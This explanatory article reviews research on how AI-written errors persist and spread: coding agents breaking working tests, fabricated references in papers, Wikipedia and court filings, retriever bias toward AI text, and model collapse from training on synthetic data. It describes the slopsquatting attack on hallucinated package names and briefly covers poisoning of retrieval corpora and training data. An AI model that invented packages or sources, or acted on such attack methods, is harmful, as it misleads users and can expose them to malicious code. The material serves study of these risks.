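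This is better evidence that errors persist and pass into later work than that they multiply. Cumulative recall kept rising at a nearly steady rate, so the agents could still add features late in the chain. Precision levelled off because they did not repair what they had broken. A low score may also reflect a single serious bug that prevents many later tests from running. That is still a failure for the user, but it differs from the feedback in the earlier arithmetic, where each flaw makes new flaws more likely.

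Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, tested agents that learned about their errors as they worked. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project and aims for the behaviour of a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent examines the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and another changes the code. The final score is a weighted average of the progress after each round:

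EvoScore = Σ γ^i·a_i ÷ Σ γ^i

Here a_i is the progress after round i. It is 1 if the agents closed the whole gap to the newer version, 0 if they are back where they started and −1 if they broke every test that used to pass. If γ is above 1, later rounds count more. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three rounds and another scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both average 0.4, but with γ = 2 the improving pair gets 0.49 and the declining pair 0.31.

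Even with this feedback, most of the 20 models broke at least one working test during a task more than three quarters of the time. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of their attempts. There was no strong sign that the problem worsened over successive rounds. Breakages became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and for 11 each breakage tended to affect fewer tests. Newer models consistently scored higher than older ones from the same company.

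### Agent code and human code as a starting point

An agent's code could also make later work harder even when it passes the existing tests. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the contents of certain functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the same tests as the human originals and did not already solve the next task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from the human version and once from its own.

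The success rate was lower with agent code than with human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four task sets, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It was higher in three combinations and tied in one. In the 454 cases where only one version led to success, the human version did so 64.3% of the time. Each attempt ran only once, so chance accounts for some of the individual differences.

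Here too, none of the four standard measures of the starting code, which included cyclomatic complexity and length, predicted which version would succeed. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function treats invalid input or errors. For instance, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. The existing tests pass either way, but a later change may depend on the error. When the agent had altered such behaviour, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. However, an AI judge could link the altered behaviour to the failing test in only about a fifth of the failures it examined.

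This is the most direct evidence that agent-written code can make an agent's next change more likely to fail, which is the kind of feedback that k represented in the earlier arithmetic. It does not give a value for k, because it compares agent code with human code, not flawed code with clean code. The comparison may also favour the human code, because its tests may depend on details that no requirement mentions and the models may have seen that code during training. The experiment has only two steps, so it cannot show whether the disadvantage grows over a longer series of changes.

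### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models have improved only slightly on the strict measure. On the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved 32 checkpoints (16.33%), three more than GPT 5.5. At a lower effort setting, Astra solved only 29, matching GPT 5.5. Progress is clearer on the less demanding measures. GPT 5.6 Sol passed 32.14% of checkpoints when only the current tests counted, and Claude Opus 5.5 got the main functions right at 73.98% of checkpoints.

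The newer models write less verbose code, but its structure has not clearly improved. In its best run, Astra had a verbosity of 0.158, half that of GPT 5.5 and below the human average of 0.19. But its erosion was 0.559, higher than GPT 5.5's 0.494. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest erosion among the newer models, at 0.467, still well above the human average of 0.34. The leaderboard averages scores over all checkpoints, so a lower score could mean that a model starts with cleaner code, that its code deteriorates more slowly, or both.

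## How AI-written errors enter the sources that people and AI systems consult

When an agent extends its own code, the mistakes it inherits are mostly its own. AI systems also look things up in sources written by many other people and programs, and a mistake in one of these sources can reach anyone who consults it. A *reference corpus* is a body of text that people and AI systems consult for facts, such as an encyclopedia, an index of scientific papers or a program's documentation.

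Many AI systems now search such sources before they answer. A program called a *retriever* finds passages that seem relevant, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. If a passage is wrong, the answer can be wrong even though the model has not changed. Training on faulty text, by contrast, alters the model's parameters. An editor who corrects an encyclopedia article changes what the next search will find, but a model that learned the error in training may repeat it until somebody retrains it.

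### How one invented claim comes to have two sources

Suppose someone pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an online encyclopedia. According to the paragraph, regulators require half-to-even rounding for metered services, and it cites a real accounting textbook that contains no such rule. An AI system writing a guide to billing software finds the article through a search engine and repeats the claim, citing the encyclopedia. When a developer asks another AI system whether the rule is real, that system finds the article and the guide and answers that two sources agree. As with the agents that repeated one another's notes, the second source adds no evidence. An encyclopedia editor looking for a better reference may then add the guide to the article, so that the two sources cite each other.

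People created such loops long before chatbots. In 2008, an American student made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this process *citogenesis* in 2011.

When a person writes the claim, it usually has no citation at first, so a careful editor can tell that something is missing, but a chatbot's paragraph often includes a plausible citation. AI systems can also take the journalist's role in the loop, so a claim can spread from page to page without any person finding it interesting enough to repeat.

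### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers can measure some of these steps in scientific references, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Even before language models were widely used, some titles couldn't be found because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers took the earlier rate of unfound titles as a baseline and counted only the excess.

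By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers added to the four collections in 2025 contained about 147,000 invented references.

Existing checks stopped few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. The researchers also examined the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in those versions. In the earlier arithmetic, these are detection rates of roughly 21% for arXiv and 15% for the journals.

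The invented papers then begin to appear in the indexes. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication, so a researcher who looks up an invented paper may find it listed. The problem also affects their own method, because they accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. An invented title would therefore have counted as real once enough authors had used it.

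Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a separate audit, told HealthDay that other papers already cite some of the invented works his team found. This doesn't prove that the later authors copied the earlier ones, since two people who use the same model may receive the same invented reference. Neither finding shows a single reference going around the whole loop.

Topaz's team published its audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 to works that did not exist. In October the team published a similar audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing, which Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes. Both found that the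 share of affected papers was small but rising:

| Papers with an invented reference | 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Physical sciences, engineering and computing | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 435 |

The Topaz and Zhao teams reach very different estimates of how many invented references appear in PubMed Central. In late 2025, Topaz's team found about 51 per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% of references works out at nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since papers there have about 51 references each. Topaz's team probably undercounted, because it checked only references that carried an identifying number, which invented references may well lack. Zhao's estimate could be too high if authors have started to cite more real works that the databases do not cover. The true number is uncertain, but both methods show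 a steep rise.

The cause is also uncertain for any particular reference. Topaz's team saw signs of *paper mills*, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers, and a few papers contained many of the invented references. In the science and engineering audit, 27 of the 619 affected papers contained more than a third of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues instead found that most of the increase came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references. They also found higher rates in papers whose wording suggested AI use, which supports the view that language models are a major cause.

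AI conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL 2026, another conference in the series, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

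Badalova and Mayr also tested five tools for finding such references. The most sensitive one, RefChecker, caught 32 of 33 problematic references but wrongly flagged 36 of 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 20 sound references but caught only 18 problematic ones. These tools could become less effective if invented entries get into the scholarly databases they check against. Some references are also only partly invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) gives an example from computing education in which the title and conference were real but every author was wrong, so a check of titles alone would accept it.

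Language models invent references much more often than invented references appear in published papers. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, which invented between 14% and 95% of the citations they supplied. It also checked 2.2 million citations from eight leading AI and security conferences and flagged about one in 870 as potentially problematic. Authors evidently discard most invented references or find their references in other ways. Nobody knows how many AI-suggested references they considered, so the share of invented references they caught can't be calculated from these two figures.

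Some papers are themselves fabricated. In 2024, Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They judged that roughly two-thirds of the papers they retrieved involved undisclosed and potentially deceptive use of the chatbot. That proportion applies only to the retrieved papers, not to Google Scholar as a whole, and the search missed papers whose authors had deleted such phrases.

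### Real sources that do not support the claim

On Wikipedia, citations to real works that don't support the text are a larger problem than citations to works that don't exist. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, ran the AI detector Pangram on the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022, and it flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026).

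Only 7% of the flagged articles had fake sources. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real and relevant sources that did not contain the information in the article. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. A program can quickly discover that a paper does not exist, but somebody has to read a real paper to find that it doesn't support a sentence.

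A sentence that fails verification may still be true, and Wiki Education did not check the 2,900 articles that Pangram had not flagged. The study therefore cannot show how much worse the flagged articles were than the others. Human writers also make citation errors. Topaz's team cites earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, although many may have been minor.

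Across the whole English Wikipedia, the AI detector Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* summarises an interview in which Lebleu, a volunteer editor and a founder of Wikipedia's AI clean-up project, gave these figures. Lebleu considers them a conservative lower bound. The fall could mean that editors were using less AI or that Pangram was missing more of the text produced by newer models.

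Wikipedia's volunteers have tightened their rules on AI-generated text in stages. In August 2025 they let administrators quickly delete certain AI-generated articles (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). By January 2026 they had also adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles, according to Wiki Education. On 20 March 2026 they extended the rule to existing articles by prohibiting the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content.

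Lebleu also says that invented references have become much rarer on Wikipedia because newer models can retrieve real sources, while citations that do not support the text are "extremely commonplace". A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in November that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The audits of scientific papers end no later than March 2026 and cover work submitted months earlier, so they could not yet show such a change. If this change is happening, counts of invented references will fall even where the text remains unreliable.

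### AI-written and wrong are different measurements

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled more than five million pages and estimated that nearly 25% contained AI-generated text by August 2026. The estimate counts an accurate product description the same as an invented medical claim, so it does not measure how polluted the web is, although people often cite the amount of AI text as evidence of this.

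The share of pages that are wrong depends on the error rates of both kinds. If a is the share of AI-written pages, and w_A and w_H are the shares of AI and human pages that are wrong, then:

share of wrong pages = a·w_A + (1 − a)·w_H

Suppose that a quarter of pages are AI-written and 4% of human pages are wrong. If 12% of AI pages are wrong, then 6% of all pages are wrong. If only 2% of AI pages are wrong, the overall figure is 3.5%, lower than it would be without them. But the number of wrong pages can rise even as their share falls. If 30 of 750 human pages are wrong, adding 250 of these more accurate AI pages would raise the number of wrong pages to 35.

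The web study also found that AI text was least common on the pages best connected by links. If people and search engines mostly use those pages, they encounter less AI text than the 25% figure suggests. AI text was also less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly cited court cases that do not exist. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about such filings. It contained 129 cases from 12 countries in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Vaquill AI (2026) reports that the total was 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

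That is a 17-fold increase in less than a year and a half, but the database does not measure how often filings contain invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The increase could reflect more invented material or more alert judges, and the database omits filings that nobody questioned.

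Courts have an advantage over journals in catching invented cases, because the other side has a strong reason to look up every case that a filing cites. An invented case does not become law when a lawyer cites it. It could enter precedent only if a judge relied on it in a decision that later lawyers could cite. But even a judge who exposes an invented case may print its name and citation in the decision, which legal databases then index. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how those databases represent invented cases. An AI system that retrieves only the passage containing the citation could miss the court's conclusion that the case is fictitious.

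### Package names that attackers can make real

Programmers routinely install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python. If an AI system recommends a package that does not exist, the installation normally fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the same recommendation then installs the attacker's code. This attack is called *slopsquatting*, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

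In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names.

A name that a model invents only once is useless for this attack. But when Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, 43% of those names appeared every time. An attacker can therefore ask a model the questions that programmers are likely to ask and register the names it repeatedly invents.

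*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which gave the prompts from a 2024 study to newer models, suggests that the problem persists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested what happens when the invented name comes from the user. It gave a coding model running on a local computer ten requests, each naming a package that the researchers had made up. The model proposed one of the packages exactly as named, switched to a similar but suspect name in three cases, and substituted real packages in the other six. The test is very small, but it shows that a model does not always pass on a false name in its input.

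Once an attacker has registered an invented package name, a check that the package exists will pass. Invented papers listed in Google Scholar create a similar problem, but the package is real and can do damage as soon as someone installs it.

### Whether search systems favour AI-written text

A false passage in a reference corpus affects an answer only if the retriever selects it. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts the first experiments on whether retrievers favor AI-written text, in which Dai and colleagues compared human-written passages with AI-written ones of the same meaning. Retrievers based on neural networks tended to rank the AI-written passages higher, a preference the researchers named *source bias*.

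Researchers disagree about why retrievers favor AI-written text. One hypothesis is that retrievers rank text as more relevant when it has low *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the bias to the examples used to train retrievers. If the passages marked as relevant in those examples share surface features with AI-written text, retrievers may learn to favor those features. If this explanation is right, better training examples could reduce the bias.

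The preference is not universal. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that it varies in older search methods, which rank passages by the words they share with the query.

Source bias makes answers less accurate when AI passages are wrong more often than human ones. In the earlier case, a quarter of pages are AI-written, and the error rates are 12% for AI pages and 4% for human ones. If the retriever is twice as likely to select an AI page, AI pages make up 40% of its results, and the share of wrong results rises from 6% to 7.2%. If the error rates were equal, as they are for paired passages with the same meaning, the bias would leave the share of wrong results unchanged, although it could still reduce the variety of sources.

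False passages can do much more damage when they concern the exact question that someone asks. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) added AI-written misinformation to the texts that question-answering systems searched, and the systems' performance fell by up to 87%. They created the false passages for the test, so the result shows how vulnerable such systems can be but does not predict the effect of ordinary AI text.

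AI tools can also give wrong answers when their sources are accurate. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that AI legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Errors in the sources probably explain few of these hallucinations, because the tools search professionally maintained legal databases. The tools can attach a wrong statement to a genuine source, as the flagged Wikipedia articles did. If someone publishes that statement, the next system to search for it will find an error that was not in the original corpus.

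### Corrections and the copies they miss

Publishers have corrected very few of the papers with invented references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged in the biomedical audit remained uncorrected. Journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers in the science and engineering audit. Retraction may be too severe when a paper's conclusions don't depend on its one invented reference, but the journal could still publish a correction.

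Correcting the original leaves its copies unchanged, as with the billing function. If a journal removes an invented reference, other papers still cite the non-existent work, and Google Scholar can continue to list it because of those citations. Suppose four pages have copied a false claim from an encyclopedia. After an editor fixes the encyclopedia, a search can find four pages with the error and one without it. An AI system that chooses the version most sources give will favour the error, and an editor who does the same may put it back in the encyclopedia.

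Wikipedia text is especially easy to copy because its licence permits reuse, and many other services draw on it. The text also spreads within the site. Wiki Education found a handful of cases where Pangram flagged a participant's draft because it included an AI-written section copied from an existing article. Corrections at the source do not always last. When Wiki Education staff proposed some of the worst AI-written articles for deletion, other editors withdrew several of the proposals.

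Someone has to find the copies of an error before correcting them. Copies that cite their source can be traced through the citation, but an AI-written paragraph that restates a claim without citing it cannot be traced this way. Some copies may also enter training corpora, and correcting the original page does not change a model already trained on one of them.

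## What happens when models are trained on earlier models' output

A *training corpus* is the data from which a model learns its parameters. AI-written text in the corpus can make a new model worse in two ways. The model may learn a false claim because the corpus repeats it, or it may lose accuracy or variety because earlier models reproduced their own training data imperfectly. The second problem is called *model collapse*. Researchers usually study it over several *generations* of models, each trained partly or entirely on the output of earlier ones.

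If most pages about metered services now claim that regulators require half-to-even rounding, a model that learns this rule has reproduced its data faithfully. It would have learned the same rule if people had written every page. Model collapse, by contrast, can happen even if every page in the first corpus is true. For example, a correct rounding rule for one unusual type of contract may disappear because an earlier model never happened to mention it. The two problems can also combine, since a collapsing model may invent claims that later models learn as facts.

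*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes collapse from two other problems with training data. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants harmful examples. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to that trait. For instance, a model can acquire a preference for owls from data that doesn't concern owls but was written by an owl-preferring model, if both started as the same model.

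### What researchers mean by collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three describe a rise in the model's error on real data, which can be any rise, a catastrophic one, or one that continues without limit. Two describe a loss of variety, in which rare cases disappear or the output loses nearly all its variation. The last three describe models that blend distinct kinds of data together, produce things the real data could never contain, or improve less than expected with more data.

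These differences have led researchers to opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took the same result as evidence that the model had not collapsed, because the error had levelled off.

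### Fitting a bell curve again and again

Suppose adult heights in a country follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A very simple generative model takes the heights of 100 adults, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and draws 100 invented heights from a bell curve with those values. The next model uses only the invented heights, fits a bell curve to them and draws another 100.

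Chance typically changes the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by about 14% in each generation. Rises and falls are about equally common, but they don't cancel out, because a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the original variance (1.14 × 0.86). The variance therefore tends to shrink by about 1% per generation, even though the formula for estimating it is unbiased.

After 100 generations, the standard deviation is typically about 6 cm. In the original population, one person in 740 is taller than two metres. If the mean stays at 170 cm, that proportion falls to about one in 18,000 after 50 generations and one in three million after 100. In roughly a quarter of runs, however, the standard deviation is larger after 100 generations than at the start. After 1,000 generations, it is larger in only about one run in 80, and it is typically less than a millimetre.

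The mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from 170 cm grows by 1 cm² per generation, without limit. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, for repeated fits of this kind, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting mean causes this unlimited growth, not the loss of the tails.

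That growth is an average over many runs, and it continues because of a few runs in which the variance becomes very large. In almost every run, the variance vanishes and the mean eventually stops moving. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers of large models can't afford to train many sequences of models and average the results.

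Shumailov and colleagues consider this kind of sampling error the main cause of collapse. They say collapse can also come from a model that is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate groups, or from errors introduced by the training procedure.

Collapse is much slower with larger samples. With a million heights per generation instead of 100, the same loss of variance would take 10,000 times as many generations. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar calculation for a model that copies the frequencies of items in a list. The time until only one item remains is proportional to the number of data points multiplied by the variety of the original data. They conclude that, in this setting, people could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun.

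Rare facts disappear much sooner than common ones. Suppose that a fact appears once in a corpus of a million documents, and a model that has learned every frequency perfectly writes a new corpus of the same size. The new corpus has a 37% chance of omitting the fact. If each new corpus replaces the last, there is a 73% chance that the fact will be gone after five generations, and no later model can recover it. The frequencies of common facts would hardly change over the same period.

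### The founding experiment

In the study that made model collapse widely known, published in *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on language. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. This lowered its perplexity on that text from 115 to 34, meaning it had become much better at predicting the text.

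The researchers then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial corpus as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the process over several generations and ran the whole experiment five times. In one version, they trained later generations without any of the original text, while in the other they added a random 10% of it to each generation's training data.

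Later generations of models trained without any of the original text predicted real text noticeably worse, although they still learned part of the task. When 10% of the original text was kept in the training data, the decline was minor. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

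The models had therefore lost variety and begun to invent things, but their error did not grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the study, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

The way the models generated text may have made the loss of variety worse. Shumailov and colleagues used *beam search*, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of choosing words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Xie and Hu note that settings which favour likely words remove rare cases from the next training set. However, repetition did not fully explain the models' poor performance, since they did even worse when Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases.

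### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the first version of this experiment, each set of generated text replaced the one before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that AI text on the internet is normally added to older text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on a set of simple children's stories, generated an equally large set from each model, and either replaced the earlier stories with the new set or added the new set to them.

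When new stories replaced old ones, the models' error on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed the same or fell. Adding stories also made the corpus larger, so the researchers ran another test in which fully synthetic corpora grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so size alone did not explain the benefit of keeping the original data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tests whether models preserve their starting data, regardless of whether people wrote it.

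In a similar test with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The same mechanism is easier to see when estimating a mean. Suppose the first dataset has T real measurements, and the first model's estimate of the mean is off by a random error e₁ with variance v. The model generates T new measurements centred on its estimate, and their average differs from that estimate by a further random error, e₂. If the new data replace the old, the second estimate is off by e₁ + e₂, the third by e₁ + e₂ + e₃, and so on. The variances of independent errors add, so after n generations the expected squared error is n·v.

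If the second model instead trains on both datasets, half of its data is centred on the first estimate plus e₂. The other half averages exactly the first estimate, so the second estimate is off by e₁ + e₂/2. The third dataset makes up a third of all the data, so its new error counts for a third, and the n-th error counts for 1/n. Variances scale with the square of these weights:

expected squared error = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

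The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. In regression, v becomes σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples added in each generation. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already analysed the case in which the data are replaced, where error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

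| Generation | Replaced by equal-sized synthetic data | Replaced by growing synthetic data | Synthetic data added to real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column shows that if the real data is discarded, a growing corpus slows the rise in error but does not stop it.

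Keeping the real data prevents the error from growing without limit, but the added synthetic data do not reduce it. After 100 generations, the model has 100 times as much data as the first one and 63% more error. With 100 times as much real data, its error would have been about a hundredth of the first model's. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that when all the later data are synthetic, an estimate from the first dataset alone is better than one that weights all the datasets equally.

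### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It found that even 1% synthetic data can make a model stop improving as its training set grows, and it counts this as collapse.

Suppose that the correct charge is 13 cents, but 10% of the training examples, all written by an earlier model, give 12. A model that minimises its average squared error will predict 12.9 cents. More examples in the same proportions remove the random noise but leave the prediction at 12.9. If a share p of the data is synthetic and its answers differ from the true ones by a mean squared distance of c², the remaining error is p²c². For a regression with d inputs and n examples, where n is much larger than d, the error is roughly:

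error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Adding data reduces the first term but not the second. The table below uses the paper's fuller formula, with σ² and c² both set to 1.

| Examples per input (n/d) | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

With 100 examples per input, 1% synthetic data hardly matters. With a million, the same 1% makes the error about 100 times as large, though still tiny. "Collapse" here means that the model stops improving, and its output may still be very good. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the minimum error but does not remove it unless their weight goes to zero.

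Dohmatob and colleagues also mixed synthetic stories into the training data of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. This slowed the models' improvement as the amount of training data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show this.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the mismatch c² fixed as the corpus grows, as if the synthetic data came from a source that never improves. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume the synthetic data's only flaw is random error from earlier models, which would be smaller if each dataset were larger. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also define collapse as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues include error that stops falling. The accumulating models in the earlier table have also collapsed by the broader definition,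 because adding synthetic data never reduces their error below its starting level.

A fixed mismatch describes latent flaws fairly well, though it is a poor description of text that improves with every new model. If models keep misreading the same type of contract and nobody notices, the number of these mistakes will grow in proportion to the size of the corpus.

### When fresh human data keep arriving

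People continue to write, so a realistic corpus gains new human data as well as new AI data. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) studied this case in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* In each round, the corpus gains a batch of real data and a batch from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything so far. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the model still converges to the true distribution. Let p describe how quickly the model would learn from clean data, and let r be the share of real data in each round. After t rounds, the model's error is at most proportional to t^(−p) or t^(−r), whichever falls more slowly, with an extra logarithmic factor when p and r are equal.

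For example, p is 1/2 for a simple average. If more than half of the new data are real, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds, just as it would with clean data. If only 20% are real, it takes 32 times as many, and at 10%, about 1,000 times as many. The model still improves in theory, but so slowly that the guarantee would have little practical use.

Consistent with this, Amin and colleagues at Google found that ordinary averaging keeps its usual speed until synthetic data exceed half of each new batch, then slows down.

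For some other tasks, Amin and colleagues found that ordinary training can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models. They studied *empirical risk minimisation*, which chooses the rule that fits the most training examples. If most examples repeat an earlier model's mistake, the mistaken rule fits best. The next model learns that rule and produces more examples of the mistake.

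Suppose the first batch of pages about rounding is entirely wrong. In every later batch, people write 40% of the pages and get the rule right, while the latest model writes the other 60%. A model that always gives the most common answer will repeat the error forever, because at least 60% of the pages in every batch contain it. A model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the corpus will get the rule right on some of its pages. The share of wrong pages in the corpus then falls to 44% after ten batches and 18% after 100. This difference helps explain how Wang and colleagues could prove convergence with any constant share of real data, while Amin and colleagues found cases where learning stalls. It also suggests that text from models that always generate the likeliest output can be harmful as training data.

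Amin and colleagues designed other learning methods that find the correct rule at any level of contamination, but their guarantees don't account for how much computation the methods take. The methods still need some correct data from outside the loop.

Both papers assume that developers have such data, but that assumption is less certain if people copy from AI systems. For example, if an encyclopedia editor repeats a rounding rule that a chatbot invented, the page is written by a human but contains the chatbot's error. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data have a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution instead of the true one. A steady supply of human text therefore protects against collapse, but it doesn't stop a model from learning a false claim that people also believe.

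### Why checking the data can reverse the result

Developers also train on synthetic data deliberately. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for language models that uses only synthetic data. A model trained this way does not necessarily collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and concludes that collapse depends on whether unstable sources feed into a model, directly or through other models. In one of its examples, a model trains entirely on synthetic data without collapsing because the model that supplies the data learns only from stable sources.

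Checking can make synthetic data more accurate than the model that produced it. Suppose a model answers 100 arithmetic problems and gets 60 right. A checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, leaving 54 correct answers and four wrong ones. The next model trains on answers that are 93% correct, up from 60%. The additional information comes from the checker. If it accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the data would shrink without becoming more accurate.

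Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that sufficiently effective verification can mitigate collapse. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites related work in which selecting synthetic data restored the usual improvement from larger training sets when a verification signal was available. A program can check a sum, but no simple program can confirm that a manual describes a contract correctly, so verification signals are easier to obtain in some fields than in others.

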